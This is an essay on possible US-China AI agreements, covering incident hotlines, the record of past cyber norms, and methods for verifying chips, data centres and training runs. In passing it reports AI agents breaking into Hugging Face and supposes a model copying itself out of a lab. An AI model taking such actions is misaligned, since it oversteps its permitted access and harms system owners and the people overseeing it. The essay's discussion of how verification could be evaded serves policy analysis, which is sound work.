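The two governments haven't said which incidents they would report or how quickly. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they also hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that Chinese negotiators had left such details for November because time was short. It calls for the two sides to define a "major risk", set reporting deadlines, and agree on consequences for failing to report.

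In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could risk starting a war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. A similar agreement on AI might cover an AI agent that breaks into foreign infrastructure or a model that copies itself out of a laboratory.

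Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warns against judging these steps as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of escalation by mistake. By that standard, even a vague channel has some value. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Yuyuan Tantian suggests penalties for failing to report, but these would take the channel beyond confidence-building, and both sides would then need a way to prove that an incident had happened.

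But the warning would have to come quickly. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face between 7 and 13 July, and the company traced the attack to them only on 20 July. If the victim had been Chinese, an honest American warning could have come a week late. Beijing would also have to believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack might well call it an accident. The other side also has to answer when contacted. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

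China also has reasons to want a wider forum. When a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were enough for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The UN includes countries that have no frontier models but would be harmed by an AI accident. But it would be slow to settle which incidents two governments should report within an hour.

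The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen the same day promised talks on nuclear risks but set no limits, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Its line that nobody can win a nuclear war repeats what Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev said in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers also repeated it in January 2022, but seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use, so the line is a poor guide to what governments do next.

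### How well cyber promises have held

Cyber operations are a better test because governments made unverified promises about them more than ten years ago. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the UN. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. Hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine the same day, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

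The norms have had little visible effect on the states that most needed restraint, though nobody can count the attacks they may have prevented. They are also easier to obey than they look. Volt Typhoon's hackers have spent years inside American infrastructure without being reported to have damaged it, so Beijing could admit to the intrusions and still argue that it had kept its promise not to damage critical infrastructure.

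A narrower agreement in September 2015 did better. Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies, but they did not rule out ordinary espionage. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But much of the fall came before the agreement. It began around the middle of 2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and while Xi was starting to tighten his control of the armed forces. By late 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

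The Obama-Xi promise seems to have helped for two or three years at most. It had some advantages that the AI promises lack. Washington had threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit, and private security firms were already acting as unofficial inspectors by investigating break-ins at the companies the promise was supposed to protect. If a Chinese or American commander lets an AI system choose a target, no outside company is likely to find out.

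### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

If the United States and China went further and agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and how they were being used.

Counting new chips is the easiest part, because only a few factories make them. Inspectors could stand at the factory gates, as they did under the INF Treaty, and register each chip that left. They could later examine a random sample. If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 chips would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance. These odds hardly depend on the total number of chips. However, sampling would miss smuggled chips, because they are not on the register.

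A registered chip's response time can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Someone cheating can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the secret key that identifies it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built such software, which customers could choose to install.

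Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 100,000 leading chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of power and extensive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 needs about as much power as a large hospital and is much easier to hide. Estimates are rough even for known sites. Cottier and Bye's highest figure for the Horinger data centre, for example, is almost four times their lowest. An inspector inside could count the chips but would still not know what they were calculating.

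In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check how an AI model was trained. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, meaning a short code that changes if the weights change at all. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including data, code and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched the record and the fingerprints on the chips.

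Repeating a developer's computation to check it is difficult because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the results may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. Inspectors would also need the developer's most valuable secrets, unless the computation were repeated on a sealed computer that neither side could read. Recent chips offer some protection of this kind, but in October 2025 researchers broke similar protections in Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government with the chips in its own building could spend far more on breaking them.

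| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips at the factory | New chips going to an undeclared owner | Chips already sold, secret factories | Technically simple, but no treaty requires it |
| Checking location by signal delay | Registered chips that have left an agreed area | Chips that are switched off or lack the feature | Early commercial software |
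| Satellite images | Large new data centres | Small sites, and what any site is doing | In routine use, with wide margins of error |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Never tried between rivals for AI |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False records of a declared run | Runs on chips outside the system | Research prototypes |

A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could in two years stay within today's cap and train a model that would now need eight times the permitted computing power. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, either by renegotiating the treaty or by trusting a committee to make the changes.

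Inspectors also could not prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. INF inspectors could watch a missile burn and know it was gone, but a copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The methods are therefore better suited to limiting what rivals train in future than to removing what they already have.

### What companies would have to accept

The INF inspectors in the United States worked outside a private factory in Utah. Its owner, Hercules, made missile parts that only the government bought, so it had no other customers to lose. An AI company, by contrast, would be giving inspectors access to the secrets its whole business depends on, and some of its competitors would be in the inspectors' home country.

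The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent. International inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants owned by private companies to check that nobody is making weapons there. Companies can cover equipment or withhold papers that are unrelated to the inspection. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because its members would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for a banned substance without learning how the company makes its profitable ones, but at an AI laboratory they would often need to check the training method, which is itself a trade secret.

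Perry World House is more optimistic about companies. It argues that many AI testing standards are already public because AI began as a commercial technology, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret military programmes. It also thinks the speed of AI matters less than people suppose, because armed forces take years to adopt what companies invent. Both points are persuasive for agreements about AI in nuclear command systems, but less so for a limit on training, where companies move fast and their newest methods are not public.

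Some of the practices that inspection would require are developing anyway. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, and the September accord between six American AI and chip companies provides for safety audits. Neither arrangement would reassure Beijing much, since the auditors are mostly American too. But they show that outsiders can examine a frontier laboratory without putting it out of business, which nobody had demonstrated a few years ago.

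The incident channel depends on companies even more directly. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company hasn't noticed or has kept to itself. California's 2025 law gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China's 48-hour rule for companies covers flaws in their own products, not attacks by an AI agent on somebody else's. Either country could require its developers to report such attacks to the national government within hours, without the other's agreement or any inspectors.
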